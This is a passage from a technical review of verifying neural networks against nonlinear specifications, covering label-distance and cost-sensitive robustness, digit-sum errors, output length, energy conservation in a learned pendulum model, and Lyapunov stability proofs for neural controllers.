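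Dathathri and colleagues also verified a quadratic specification for a variational autoencoder, which consists of one network that compresses an image into a short code and another, the decoder, that reconstructs the image from the code. The specification requires the squared distance between an image and its reconstruction to stay below 40.97 when the code moves within a small box. This threshold is the median squared distance from a digit image to the nearest image with a different label. Interval bounds proved the specification for half of the images at a radius of roughly 0.01 standard deviations of the code. The semidefinite method proved it for the same share at a radius of roughly 0.5, on a decoder with about 10,000 neurons.

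The method needed up to three hours per image on a graphics processor for the convolutional classifiers, and its bounds became looser as the networks grew. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite relaxations to tighten bound propagation for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. It handles models with 65,000 neurons and over 2 million parameters, for which standard linear and semidefinite programs take too much computation. Its guarantees concern robustness, so a nonlinear specification on a network of that size would still need its own relaxation.

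## Can a classifier be proved to make only mild mistakes?

Norm-bounded robustness counts every change of label as a failure, whether the classifier mistakes a hamster for a mouse or for a lorry. Qin and colleagues wanted a specification that distinguishes these mistakes. Their motivating example was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 categories are sorted into larger groups. "Hamster" and "mouse" both belong to "small mammals", and many applications can tolerate a mix-up within a group better than one between groups.

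### The label-distance specification

Let $d(i,j)$ be a distance between the true label $i$ and another label $j$, with $d(i,i) = 0$. The classifier gives label $j$ the probability $P(j \mid x)$, so the expected distance between its prediction and the truth is a weighted average, and the specification limits it to a threshold:

$$\sum_j d(i,j)\, P(j \mid x) \;\le\; \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{in}}.$$

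This is the expected-cost inequality from the previous section with distances as the costs, so the verifier can relax the exponentials with the same chords and tangents and only has to solve a linear program.

Qin and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories have no built-in hierarchy, so they took the distances from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. WordNet's path similarity is a score that falls as the route between two nouns through the tree gets longer. For two different CIFAR-10 labels it is at most 1/3, and they subtracted it from 1/3 to get a distance. Their table has the following ranges.

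| Pair of labels | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 0.00 to 0.22 |
| Two animals | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| A vehicle and an animal | 0.26 to 0.28 |

They set $\epsilon = 0.23$, in the gap between 0.22 and 0.26, so that all vehicles count as similar to one another and so do all animals. If a classifier always put all its probability on one label, the specification would hold exactly when that label stayed in the right group.

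The verifier resolved almost every image. For all radii up to 6/255, the gap between the adversarial bound, computed with an attack that restarted from 20 random points, and the verification bound was below 0.9 percentage points. This is a strong result for the relaxation, but its value also depends on what the specification requires.

### What the threshold lets through

Real classifiers spread their probability over several labels, and then the threshold behaves oddly. The distances in Qin and colleagues' table give these results for a photograph of an aeroplane:

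| Probabilities | Most likely label | Expected distance | Within 0.23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% truck | truck | 0.220 | yes |
| 80% truck, 20% cat | truck | 0.232 | no |
| 80% cat, 20% aeroplane | cat | 0.224 | yes |
| 90% cat, 10% aeroplane | cat | 0.252 | no |
| 10% for each of the ten labels | none | 0.225 | yes |

A classifier that calls the aeroplane a cat with 80% probability passes, and one that calls it a truck with 80% probability fails. The specification was meant to forbid calling it a cat and tolerate calling it a truck. Qin and colleagues say they aim to keep the probability of a large-distance mistake small. But every label in the wrong group has a distance of at least 0.26, so an expected distance of 0.23 only guarantees that the wrong group gets at most $0.23/0.26$, or 88%, of the probability.

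The last row matters most. If all ten labels get equal probability, the expected distance is the average of the true label's row in the distance table, which is between 0.19 and 0.225 for every label. A network that ignored its input and always gave each label a probability of 10% would therefore satisfy the specification on every image at every radius, and its verification bound would be 100%.

This problem arises because the distances fall in a narrow range. The worst mistake has a distance of 0.28 and a fairly mild one 0.22, so a threshold between them is at least about 80% of the maximum. If the distance were 0 within a group and 1 between groups, the expected distance would be the total probability of the wrong group. A threshold of 1/7 would then guarantee that the most likely label is in the right group. For an animal photograph, the six animal labels would share at least 6/7 of the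 probability, so one of them would have at least 1/7, and no vehicle could have more. The verifier would solve the same kind of linear program with different numbers.

If only the predicted label matters, the softmax can be avoided altogether. For an image of a vehicle and an animal label $a$, take

$$F_a(y) = \min_{v \,\in\, \text{vehicles}} (y_a - y_v).$$

This is negative whenever at least one vehicle has a higher logit than $a$. If it is negative for all six animals, the predicted label is a vehicle. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so a verifier can maximise it exactly by maximising $z$ subject to $z \le y_a - y_v$ for each vehicle $v$. Any loss of precision would then come only from the relaxation of the layers. Qin and colleagues did not test this form.

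### Why 93.5% and 24.61% can describe one network

Qin and colleagues trained two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with a method that penalises violations of provable robustness, using a heavier penalty for model A than for model B. They describe the two models as similar in accuracy, but the verification bounds for the label-distance specification were 93.5% for model A and 84.3% for model B. They do not state the radius used for this comparison.

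Model A's label provably stays the same within a radius of 8/255 for only 24.61% of test images. For model B, the figure is 39.25% at the much smaller radius of 2/255. Part of the difference between 93.5% and 24.61% may come from the radius, since the label-distance curves that Qin and colleagues discuss cover radii up to 6/255, but most of it probably comes from the specifications.

For an aeroplane, the relaxed objective $\sum_j (d_j - \epsilon)\,e^{y_j}$ has a coefficient of $-0.23$ on the aeroplane's exponential and only $+0.05$ on the cat's. If the other labels are negligible, the specification fails when

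$$0.05\, e^{y_{\text{cat}}} > 0.23\, e^{y_{\text{aeroplane}}},$$

which means that the cat's logit must exceed the aeroplane's by more than $\ln 4.6$, about 1.5. Robustness fails as soon as the cat's logit is ahead at all. It also fails when the label changes from aeroplane to ship, a change that the other specification never penalises, and in its usual form it fails on every image that the network gets wrong before any perturbation. A robust image almost always satisfies the label-distance specification, because the true label then has the largest probability. The exceptions are extreme, such as an aeroplane whose probability is split evenly between "aeroplane" and the six animals, with an expected distance of 0.234.

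Flat predictions may also explain some of the 93.5%. A network can keep its label-distance score low by never being confident, and a heavy penalty on robustness violations can push it toward this, because logits that barely change with the input are easy to bound. Qin and colleagues do not report the probabilities, so it is unclear how many of model A's proofs depend on flat predictions. The leniency also makes the small gap between the bounds less surprising. If most images satisfy a specification by a wide margin, even a fairly loose relaxation proves it.

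To show that the difference between the models was meaningful, Qin and colleagues mapped their decisions. They blended photographs of an aeroplane, a ship and a truck in varying proportions to form a flat surface of images, and coloured each point by the label that the network chose. Some blends were labelled bird, cat or frog. In a second set of maps, made from a truck, a ship and an automobile, some were labelled aeroplane or cat. Model A labelled the blends as vehicles more consistently. This fits the verification bounds, but two sets of maps are weak evidence, and the blends lie far outside the small boxes that the proofs cover.

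### Proofs against particular mistakes

WordNet distances are symmetric, but the harm done by a misclassification often is not. Calling a malignant tumour benign is usually worse than the reverse. A cost matrix can express this, with an entry $C_{jk}$ for mistaking class $j$ for class $k$. Each proof concerns an image with one true label, so a verifier needs only one row of the matrix at a time.

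Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, built a cost matrix into verified training. They argue that training for overall robustness uses much of a network's capacity to prevent mistakes that do little harm. Their method worked for several kinds of cost matrix, but they say it applies only to toy models and simple perturbations, because certifiable robustness in general was feasible only in those settings.

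Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the size limit by changing the classifier. Randomized smoothing takes any network and builds a new classifier from it, which returns the label that the network gives most often when one adds random Gaussian noise to the input. If the top label wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no perturbation of Euclidean length below

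$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

can change the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Xin and colleagues replace $p_B$ with the largest probability among the labels that would be costly mistakes. Mistakes that cost nothing no longer limit the radius.

Suppose an image of an aeroplane gets probabilities of 60% for aeroplane, 35% for ship and 5% for cat under noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, and only mistaking it for an animal counts as a serious error. The ordinary radius is 0.16, because ship is a close second. The cost-sensitive radius ignores ship and is 0.47. Within 0.47, an attacker might change the prediction to ship but not to cat. This is a guarantee about the predicted label, which the expected label distance does not give.

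Unlike a proof by convex relaxation, this guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of noisy samples, so each certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee also covers perturbations of limited Euclidean length, whereas Qin and colleagues limit the change to each pixel.

On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.5, Xin and colleagues certified 92.4% of the relevant images when only one specific mistake counted as serious, compared with 58.0% for the best standard training method they tested. When any mistake on one chosen class counted as serious, they certified 54.8%, compared with 27.3%. Overall certified accuracy stayed at about 67% in both cases. At a radius of 0.25 with a single serious mistake, their method and Zhang and Evans's convex relaxation certified nearly the same share of images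 (93.5% and 92.4%), but their method was more accurate (80.9% compared with 61.2%). With several mistakes of unequal severity, the accuracy gap narrowed to 1.5 points in one setting. They report that Zhang and Evans's method is not feasible on their larger datasets.

One of those datasets contains photographs of skin lesions. Xin and colleagues treated calling a malignant lesion benign as ten times as serious as the reverse error. Their training raised the certified share from 21.1%, the best result for a standard method, to 34.4%. The same classifier recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, even without an attack. A certificate against attacks adds little for lesions the classifier already misses, so the certified share means little without the ordinary error rates.

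A hierarchy can also let a classifier give a less specific label instead of abstaining. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies this to systems that label every pixel of an image. Earlier smoothing methods abstain on a pixel when no label is probable enough under noise. If the noisy samples alternate between "rider" and "person", the hierarchical method certifies the label "human". Certified accuracy ignores this loss of detail, so the paper warns against using it to compare the method with ordinary ones.

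More recent work on label hierarchies often gives statistical guarantees. Conformal methods use labelled examples to calibrate how cautious a prediction must be, so that the average error rate on new examples from the same source stays below a chosen level. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) allows prediction sets to include groups of labels as well as individual labels. In one experiment that aimed to include the correct label 99.97% of the time, its sets contained 1.23 items on average and covered 4.12 individual labels. The standard method's sets contained 2.67 individual labels on average, so the hierarchy gave shorter but less specific answers.

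*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) uses a loss similar to the label distance. The classifier may answer with a label, with its group or with "anything". The loss is 0 if the answer includes the truth, and otherwise half the number of steps the answer must move up the tree to include it. For a photograph of a hamster, the loss is 0 for "small mammals", 1/2 for "mouse" and 1 for "truck". These losses are spread over the whole range, unlike the WordNet distances. But a guarantee on the average loss does not cover an image that an attacker has altered, and it permits some severe mistakes as long as they are rare.

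### Errors in a sum of digits

The severity of a mistake can also depend on what a larger system does with the prediction. Qin and colleagues give the example of accounting software that reads handwritten amounts and adds them up. If it reads one digit 3 too high and another 3 too low, the total is still right, but if it reads both too high, the errors add up.

Dvijotham and colleagues had already studied a version of this in 2018. An attacker gets two images of digits and a total perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which it can divide between them as it likes. The question is how far the sum of the two predicted digits can move from the true sum $s$:

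$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \left|\,\text{label}(x_a) + \text{label}(x_b) - s\,\right| \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \|x_a - x_a^{\text{nom}}\| \le \epsilon_a, \quad \|x_b - x_b^{\text{nom}}\| \le \epsilon_b, \quad \epsilon_a + \epsilon_b \le \epsilon.
\end{aligned}
$$

They omit the details of how they encoded this problem. One sound way is to find, for each image and each wrong label, the largest radius at which the verifier can still rule the label out. Suppose the attacker can perturb two images by a total of 0.10. For an image of a 3, the verifier rules out the label 8 up to a radius of 0.06. For an image of a 5, it rules out 6 up to 0.03 and 9 up to 0.07. It rules out all other wrong labels up to 0.10. Misreading the images as 8 and 6 takes a total perturbation of at least 0.09, which is within the limit, and gives a sum of 14 instead of 8. Misreading them as 8 and 9 takes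 at least 0.13, which exceeds the limit. The error in the sum is therefore at most 6. If the attacker could perturb each image by up to 0.10, the bound would be 9.

Dvijotham and colleagues plotted their upper bound against the best attack on two randomly chosen images, using a sigmoid network with two hidden layers that was trained to resist attacks. They describe the bounds as tight. Two images are enough to demonstrate that the method runs, but too few to estimate how tight the bounds are in general.

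In 2019 Qin and colleagues replaced the worst predicted sum with the expected error. With $N$ images, possible predictions $j_1, \dots, j_N$ and the true sum $s$, the specification is

$$\sum_{j_1, \dots, j_N} P(j_1 \mid x_1) \cdots P(j_N \mid x_N)\, \left|\, j_1 + \dots + j_N - s \,\right| \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

They took $N = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1$, and gave each image its own box instead of a shared budget. Unlike the label-distance threshold, this specification depends on the network's confidence. If the network gives each of two images 80% for the right digit and 20% for a digit four higher, both predicted labels are correct but the expected error is 1.6, which violates the specification. For their digit classifier, a network of two linear layers with 15,880 parameters, only 72.6% of pairs satisfied the specification without any perturbation. For four digits, the share was 53.3%.

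The relaxation is much looser here than for label distances. The paper's main text and appendix also give different gaps for two digits on model A, and Qin and colleagues do not explain why.

| Digits in the sum | Gap at radius 2/255 | Gap at radius 6/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (main text) | under 1.5 points | about 13 points |
| 2 (appendix) | 4.2 points | 19.9 points |
| 3 (appendix) | 14.1 points | 49.7 points |
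| 4 (appendix) | 26.1 points | 51.8 points |

At the larger radius, the gap barely grows from three to four digits, but it has almost no room left to grow. At most 53.3% of the four-digit sums satisfy the specification, so a gap of 51.8 points leaves a verification bound of at most 1.5%. The relaxation may therefore still be getting worse.

Qin and colleagues suspect that the products of probabilities cause the looseness. Multiplying out the denominators for two images, with logits $y$ and $y'$, gives

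$$\sum_{j,k} \left(|j + k - s| - \epsilon\right) e^{y_j}\, e^{y'_k} \;\le\; 0,$$

a sum of 100 terms. For four images there are 10,000. Each product equals the exponential of $y_j + y'_k$, and the range of a sum of logits is as wide as the separate ranges together. If every logit ranges over $[0, 1]$, the exponent in a product of three ranges over $[0, 3]$, where the largest chord error is about 30 times as large as on $[0, 1]$. Qin and colleagues suggest signomial relaxations, which handle sums of such exponentials together, as a possible remedy.

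The 2018 approach avoids this difficulty because the verifier only has to determine whether each label is reachable for each image. These are linear specifications, and the results can be combined with ordinary arithmetic. However, the approach bounds the worst sum of predicted labels and cannot account for the network's confidence.

### Counting how often a prediction changes

Dvijotham and colleagues used the same division of labour for predictions over time. They trained networks on the commit histories of 10,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and record each change as a commit. Each day, the network predicts whether a repository will have more than 40 commits by day 250. Its inputs include the share of time remaining and the progress towards 40 commits, both scaled to between 0 and 1. Users would want the forecast to settle down, because one that an attacker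 can flip back and forth by slightly changing the inputs is of little use, even if each error is harmless.

The specification limits the number of switches between "yes" and "no" when an attacker may change the features by up to 3% at every step. A count of switches jumps from one whole number to the next, so gradients and convex relaxations are no help with it directly. Dvijotham and colleagues split the problem in two. First, the verifier checks for each time step which answers it cannot rule out. Then dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by extending the solutions of shorter ones, finds the sequence of remaining answers with the most switches. Let $R_t$ be the answers that remain possible at step $t$, and $M_t(c)$ the largest number of switches in any sequence that ends with answer $c$ at step $t$. Then

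$$M_t(c) = \max_{c' \in R_{t-1}} \left( M_{t-1}(c') + [\,c \ne c'\,] \right),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are four steps, and the verifier proves that the first answer is "no" and the last is "yes" but cannot rule out either answer at the two middle steps.

| Step | Possible answers | Most switches ending in "no" | Most switches ending in "yes" |
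|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | – |
| 2 | no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | no, yes | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | – | 3 |

No attack within the allowed changes can cause more than 3 switches. This bound is sound because the verifier never removes an answer that an attacker can reach. It may be too high because the verifier may keep an answer that no attacker can reach, and keeping one such answer can add two switches. The computation in the second stage grows linearly with the number of steps, although the number of possible sequences doubles with each undecided step.

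Dvijotham and colleagues averaged the result over 100 repositories not used in training. They plotted the upper bound on the number of switches next to the number that the best attack achieved, and tracked the gap between the two over the 250 days. Attackers could easily change the early predictions, when little information was available.

### Limiting the length of an output

Some models produce outputs of no fixed length, such as captions and translations, and an output that never ends can cause problems even if each word in it is harmless. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker could overload an online service with inputs that cause very long outputs, and that software that processes the output may fail if it requires a certain length. Their specification requires the output length $\ell(x)$ to be at most $\hat{K}$ for every input $x$ in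 a set $\mathcal{S}$.

The models they studied write one word or symbol (a token) at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, picks the token with the highest logit, and uses it as input to the next step. It stops when it picks a special end token. The output length is a whole number with no useful gradient, so the attack instead lowers the end token's logit relative to the highest other logit at every step so far, until the model continues past the point where it would have stopped.

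This attack was effective against a public German-to-English translation model. When the attacker could replace every token of the input, about 10% of attacks led to outputs of more than 100 tokens, and one 3-token input produced an output of 575. The long outputs often ended in one or a few repeated words. An attack that directly changed the model's internal representations of the words, which no longer had to correspond to real words, produced more than 500 tokens every time. Even random substitution sometimes worked, once turning a 6-token sentence into an output of 312 tokens.

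A captioning model called Show-and-Tell was much harder to attack. The longest caption in its training data had 20 words. Wang and colleagues tried to make it write longer ones by changing pixels, scaled from $-1$ to $1$, by up to 0.5, and succeeded on one of 500 photographs. The failed attacks do not prove that the model is robust.

For this reason they wrote a verifier, but they used a different method from the convex relaxations of the other DeepMind papers. Mixed-integer programming describes the network exactly, with linear constraints and some variables that can only be 0 or 1. One such variable for each ReLU records whether it is active. Wang and colleagues add one for each token at each step, and constraints make the variable of the highest-scoring token 1 and the others 0. If $\delta_y$ is the variable for token $y$ and $\text{emb}_y$ its representation inside the model, then the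 next input is

$$\sum_y \delta_y \, \text{emb}_y,$$

which is linear in the variables. The choice of a token, which would otherwise be a sudden jump, thus fits into the program. The verifier lays out $\hat{K}$ steps of the model one after another and solves

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \; \min_{t = 1, \dots, \hat{K}} \left[ \max_{z \ne \text{end}} o_t[z] - o_t[\text{end}] \right],$$

where $o_t[z]$ is the logit of token $z$ at step $t$. A positive value means that some input keeps another token ahead of the end token at every step, so the output is too long. A negative value proves that the model always stops in time. The method is complete, but the number of yes-or-no variables grows with the vocabulary and the number of steps, and the solver may have to search a huge number of combinations.

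Wang and colleagues ran the verifier only on a small model of their own, which reads images of one to three handwritten digits and writes the digits out in order with 91.2% accuracy. The specification was that the output is never longer than the correct answer. With 30 minutes per image, the solver proved this for small perturbations. Attacks on 100 images found no violations at radii up to 0.01 on the same pixel scale, but succeeded at larger radii. At a radius of 0.1, the model read one image of "6 1" as "6 1 1", and at 0.25 it read an image of a single 3 as "3 3 5 3". At intermediate radii, the solver ran out of time on a large share of images without finding a proof or a counterexample.

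The question about Show-and-Tell therefore remained unanswered. Show-and-Tell and the translation model use recurrent layers with sigmoid functions, which the ReLU encoding does not describe exactly, and their vocabularies are far larger than the set of ten digits.

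## Can a learned model of motion be proved to obey a physical law?

The specifications for classifiers and captioning models limit what a network may output for inputs near a given example. Under a physical law, whether a predicted state is acceptable also depends on the state before it. Qin and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next state of a damped pendulum, which loses energy to friction as it swings, and tried to prove that the predictions never add energy.

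### A pendulum that must not gain energy

The pendulum's state consists of its horizontal position $w$, its vertical position $h$ and its angular velocity $\omega$. For a pendulum of mass $m$ and length $l$, with gravitational acceleration $g$, the energy is

$$E(w, h, \omega) = mgh + \tfrac{1}{2}\, m l^2 \omega^2.$$

The first term is potential energy and the second is kinetic energy. If the network predicts the next state $(w', h', \omega')$, the specification is

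$$E(w', h', \omega') \le E(w, h, \omega).$$

The inequality requires only that energy never rise, although Qin and colleagues call it conservation of energy. Conservation would require energy to stay constant, which a trained network can achieve only to within some tolerance. A network can also satisfy the inequality without modelling a pendulum's motion, for example by copying its input or by always predicting a pendulum hanging at rest, which has the least possible energy. A proof therefore rules out predictions that gain energy, but other errors can only be checked by measuring accuracy on test data.

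Qin and colleagues used the physics simulator MuJoCo to generate 90,000 pairs of states 0.1 seconds apart, and set aside 27,000 of the pairs for testing. The pendulum was 0.5 m long. The network read the cosine and sine of its angle and one tenth of its angular velocity, so that every input lay between $-1$ and $1$. The network's 120 parameters are consistent with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and no biases.

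They trained two such networks. Model B minimised only the absolute error of the predicted state. The loss for model A had two more terms, where $x_T$ is the true next state:

$$\|f(x) - x_T\|_1 + |E(f(x)) - E(x_T)| + \max(0,\; E(f(x)) - E(x)).$$

The middle term penalises energy that is too high or too low, and the last term penalises any energy gain. Both apply only to the training states. The loss includes no provable bound, so this is not verified training.

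### The better-verified model had the larger error

A radius of 0.01 around a test state allows the position to vary by about 5 mm in each direction and the angular velocity by 0.1 radians per second. At a radius of 0.06, the two models compared as follows.

| Model | Average one-step test error | Test points with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| A (energy penalties) | 0.072 | 64.16% |
| B (no energy penalties) | 0.054 | 34.53% |

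Model A's one-step error was a third larger than Model B's, but it was more accurate over a long run. Qin and colleagues had each model predict 200 steps, or 20 seconds, by feeding its predictions back in as inputs. Model A stayed much closer to the simulator, and its pendulum eventually came to rest at the vertical. Model B's pendulum kept oscillating.

The two results are compatible because errors of equal size can have different effects when they accumulate. Suppose friction removes 2% of a pendulum's energy in each step. After 200 steps, less than 2% of the energy is left. A model that omits this loss makes only a small error in each step, but its pendulum never slows down. Errors that sometimes add energy and sometimes remove it would partly cancel.

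The evidence for this explanation is weak. Qin and colleagues plotted only one trajectory for each model, and model A's training also penalized predictions with too little energy. The model's good long run may be due as much to that penalty as to the one-sided property that the verifier checks.

Qin and colleagues also checked the property by brute force, on a grid of 239,000 points, to see how many proofs the relaxation missed. At radii up to 0.02, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of the test points, and the relaxation proved the property for 70.00%. At 0.06, the gap was 22.05 percentage points. The relaxation ran about ten times faster than the grid search on the same hardware.

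They write that these tests used model A, but the numbers fit only model B. Adding 22.05 points to model A's 64.16% gives 86.21%. The share cannot rise from 73.98% to 86.21% as the boxes grow, because a larger box contains every violation in a smaller one. For model B the sum is 56.58%, which is possible. If the tests did use model B, it breaks the law somewhere within a radius of 0.02 for about a quarter of the test points.

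### States between grid points and states no pendulum can have

A grid check proves the property only with a margin, because the property could fail between grid points. Suppose $F$, the gain in energy, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every state in the box lies within $r$ of a grid point. If $F \le -Lr$ at every grid point, then $F \le 0$ throughout the box. Qin and colleagues call the grid a "golden baseline" that can prove the property, but they report no such margin, so 73.98% is an upper estimate, like an adversarial bound. The true share lies between 70.00% and 73.98%.

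Brute force is also practical only because the state has just three dimensions. The 239,000 points amount to about 62 per axis, and the same spacing in six dimensions would take about 57 billion points.

The boxes cause a different problem. The cosine and sine of an angle satisfy $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, but a box around them also contains pairs that do not, and no pendulum can be in such a state. Write $c$ for the height of the weight above the pivot in pendulum lengths, so that $c = -1$ at the bottom, and $s$ for $\omega/10$. For this pendulum, the energy per kilogram in joules is

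$$4.905\,c + 12.5\,s^2.$$

A pendulum hanging at rest has $c = -1$ and $s = 0$. A box of radius 0.02 around this state includes $c = -1.02$, which is below the lowest point the weight can reach. For that input, the specification requires the network to predict an energy at least 0.098 joules per kilogram below the true minimum. A network that has learned the physics well will predict a state close to rest and fail, so the verifier has to reject the whole box because of an input that cannot occur.

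The verifier could exclude this input by adding one constraint. The squares of the cosine and sine are separate variables in the matrix $X$ of the quadratic relaxation, so the requirement that they sum to 1 is linear in $X$. The relaxation that Qin and colleagues state does not include this constraint. The network's outputs are not constrained to the circle either, which makes the specification too lenient. A predicted height below the lowest point has an impossibly low energy, so it satisfies the inequality more easily.

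Real states near rest are also difficult. At rest, the energy is already at its minimum, so any physically possible prediction other than rest breaks the law. Friction removes energy at a rate proportional to $\omega^2$, so the permitted loss shrinks towards zero as the pendulum slows, while the network's errors generally do not. The verifier's looseness matters most here too. It replaces the square of the predicted $s$ with a chord, which overstates the energy by up to $12.5\,r^2$, where $r$ is half the width of the prediction's interval. This is 0.005 joules per kilogram for $r = 0.02$ and 0.045 for $r = 0.06$. The larger error is more than a third of the kinetic energy of a pendulum turning at 1 radian per second, which is 0.125 joules per kilogram, but only 0.4% of the kinetic energy at 10 radians per second.

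### When cross products matter

The semidefinite constraint can tighten only products of different quantities. The pendulum's energy contains no such products, so the small gains that Qin and colleagues reported from the constraint on model B remain unexplained.

Power grids are a case where the constraint should help. The power on a line depends on the product of the voltages at its two ends, so a network that proposes voltages for a given demand has specifications full of cross products. Take three nodes joined in a triangle by direct-current lines of conductance 10, in units where the normal voltage is 1, and let each voltage range from 0.95 to 1.05. The power lost as heat is

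$$10\left[(v_1 - v_2)^2 + (v_2 - v_3)^2 + (v_3 - v_1)^2\right],$$

which is at most 0.2. Chords and McCormick inequalities alone allow 0.3, because they let each pair of voltages deviate in opposite directions at once. The semidefinite constraint reduces the bound to 0.225. A specification that limits the loss to 0.25 is therefore provable with the constraint and not without it.

The central law of a grid is that the power flowing into each node equals the power the node consumes. The network's input contains the demand and its output contains the voltages, so this law, like the pendulum's, relates input to output. It is an equation, so a verifier has to prove that the mismatch stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ for some tolerance $\tau$, which takes two quadratic inequalities per node. The relaxation limits how small $\tau$ can be. On a single line with the voltage ranges above, the power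 $10\,v_1(v_1 - v_2)$ is zero when both voltages are 1, but the relaxation allows values up to 0.05. With alternating current, each voltage has two components, and the formulas are still quadratic.

### Stability proofs for neural controllers

Control engineers use the same kind of inequality to prove that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function $V$ is a measure of distance from a desired state that behaves like energy. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, require three conditions, with the desired state at the origin:

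$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V(f(x, \pi(x))) - V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for } x \ne 0.$$

Here $f$ is the known physics of the system and $\pi$ is a neural network that controls it. $V$ has to be found, whereas Qin and colleagues, who learned the physics, took $E$ from a textbook. Ordinary energy cannot serve as $V$ for a motor that balances a pendulum upright, because the upright position has the most potential energy. $V$ is therefore often a second neural network, trained together with the controller.

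The inequality covers only one step, but it can be used to prove what happens over any number of steps. Suppose a verifier proves that $V$ decreases at the next step from every state in a box, and let $c^*$ be the smallest value of $V$ in the surrounding ring that a single step can reach. If the system starts inside the box with $V < c^*$, then $V$ is lower still after one step, so the new state cannot be in the ring and must be in the box. The same argument applies to each later step. The set of such starting states is a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system returns to the origin.

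The decrease vanishes at the origin, which causes the same trouble as the pendulum near rest. Take the system $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.25\,x_t^3$ with $V = x^2$. In one step, $V$ falls by

$$x^2\left[1 - (0.5 + 0.25\,x^2)^2\right],$$

which is positive for $0 < x^2 < 2$. Near the origin the fall is only about $0.75\,x^2$, so a verifier whose bound is too high by 0.001 fails wherever $|x|$ is below about 0.037. Splitting the region into smaller cells improves the bounds, but a cell that contains the origin can never have a maximum below zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the origin. They note that this can show that the system gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* aims to close this gap: the 2025 paper claims to establish the Lyapunov conditions for every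 state in the verified domain.

For continuous time, the condition becomes $\nabla V(x)^\top f(x) < 0$, where $f$ now gives the rate of change of the state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended a neural network verifier to bound this product. They report that the extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas that earlier work relied on. dReal is still used for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses it to confirm the Lyapunov conditions for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. A numerical check suggested that the controller works on a larger region than the proof covers.

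### Training a controller to be provable

Most controllers of this kind learn from counterexamples. A gradient search finds states where $V$ fails to decrease, and training corrects the networks there. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such networks are hard to verify because training doesn't account for the bounds that the verifier will compute. The paper instead uses verified training, with a loss that includes a provable upper bound on the violation over whole boxes of states.

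For a box $\mathcal{B}$ around the target, their specification is

$$V(x_t) < \rho \;\Rightarrow\; V(x_{t+1}) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x_t) \;\text{ and }\; x_{t+1} \in \mathcal{B},$$

for a small constant $\kappa > 0$. It demands nothing of states where $V \ge \rho$, so the networks could satisfy it by making $V$ large almost everywhere. An extra loss term prevents this by rewarding a large region with $V < \rho$.

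A single bound over all of $\mathcal{B}$ would be useless, so training starts from a coarse division into smaller boxes. After each epoch, it halves each box that still lacks a proof, along the dimension that lowers the loss most. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to about 29 million. Of these, 95.6% needed no further splitting, and a separate verifier finished the rest. The table shows the results, with certified volume as a share of $\mathcal{B}$'s volume.

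| System | State variables | Share of the box certified | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering range | 2 | 58% | 3.0 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 8.4% | 2.7 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.0% | 49 s |
| The same drone, with its state estimated from measurements | 8 | 0.11% | 0.8 h |

The drone results are a large advance on the previous best method. With six variables, that method took 1.1 hours to certify a region 1/16 the size, and with eight it took 8.9 hours to certify one 1/164 the size. The certified shares are still small, but part of their decline as variables are added is geometric, since even the largest ellipsoid that fits in a box fills only 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, has been tried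 only on low-dimensional systems, and that verification may fail when there are too many dimensions.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli used smaller networks, with 177 parameters in the controllers and 321 to 342 in the Lyapunov networks. On the same box for the inverted pendulum, with angle and angular velocity between $-12$ and 12, their best type of network certified an average area of 132, compared with 505 for Shi and colleagues. One likely reason is that Ledesma Martin and Pauli require $V$ to decrease throughout the box, not only where $V$ is below a threshold. When they enlarged the box step by step without retraining, up to a limit of 30, the average rose to 821. A neural $V$ was not always better. For the path-following vehicle, a quadratic function certified an average area of 55.8 after enlargement, more than twice the 24.2 of the best neural one.

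### Following the system step by step

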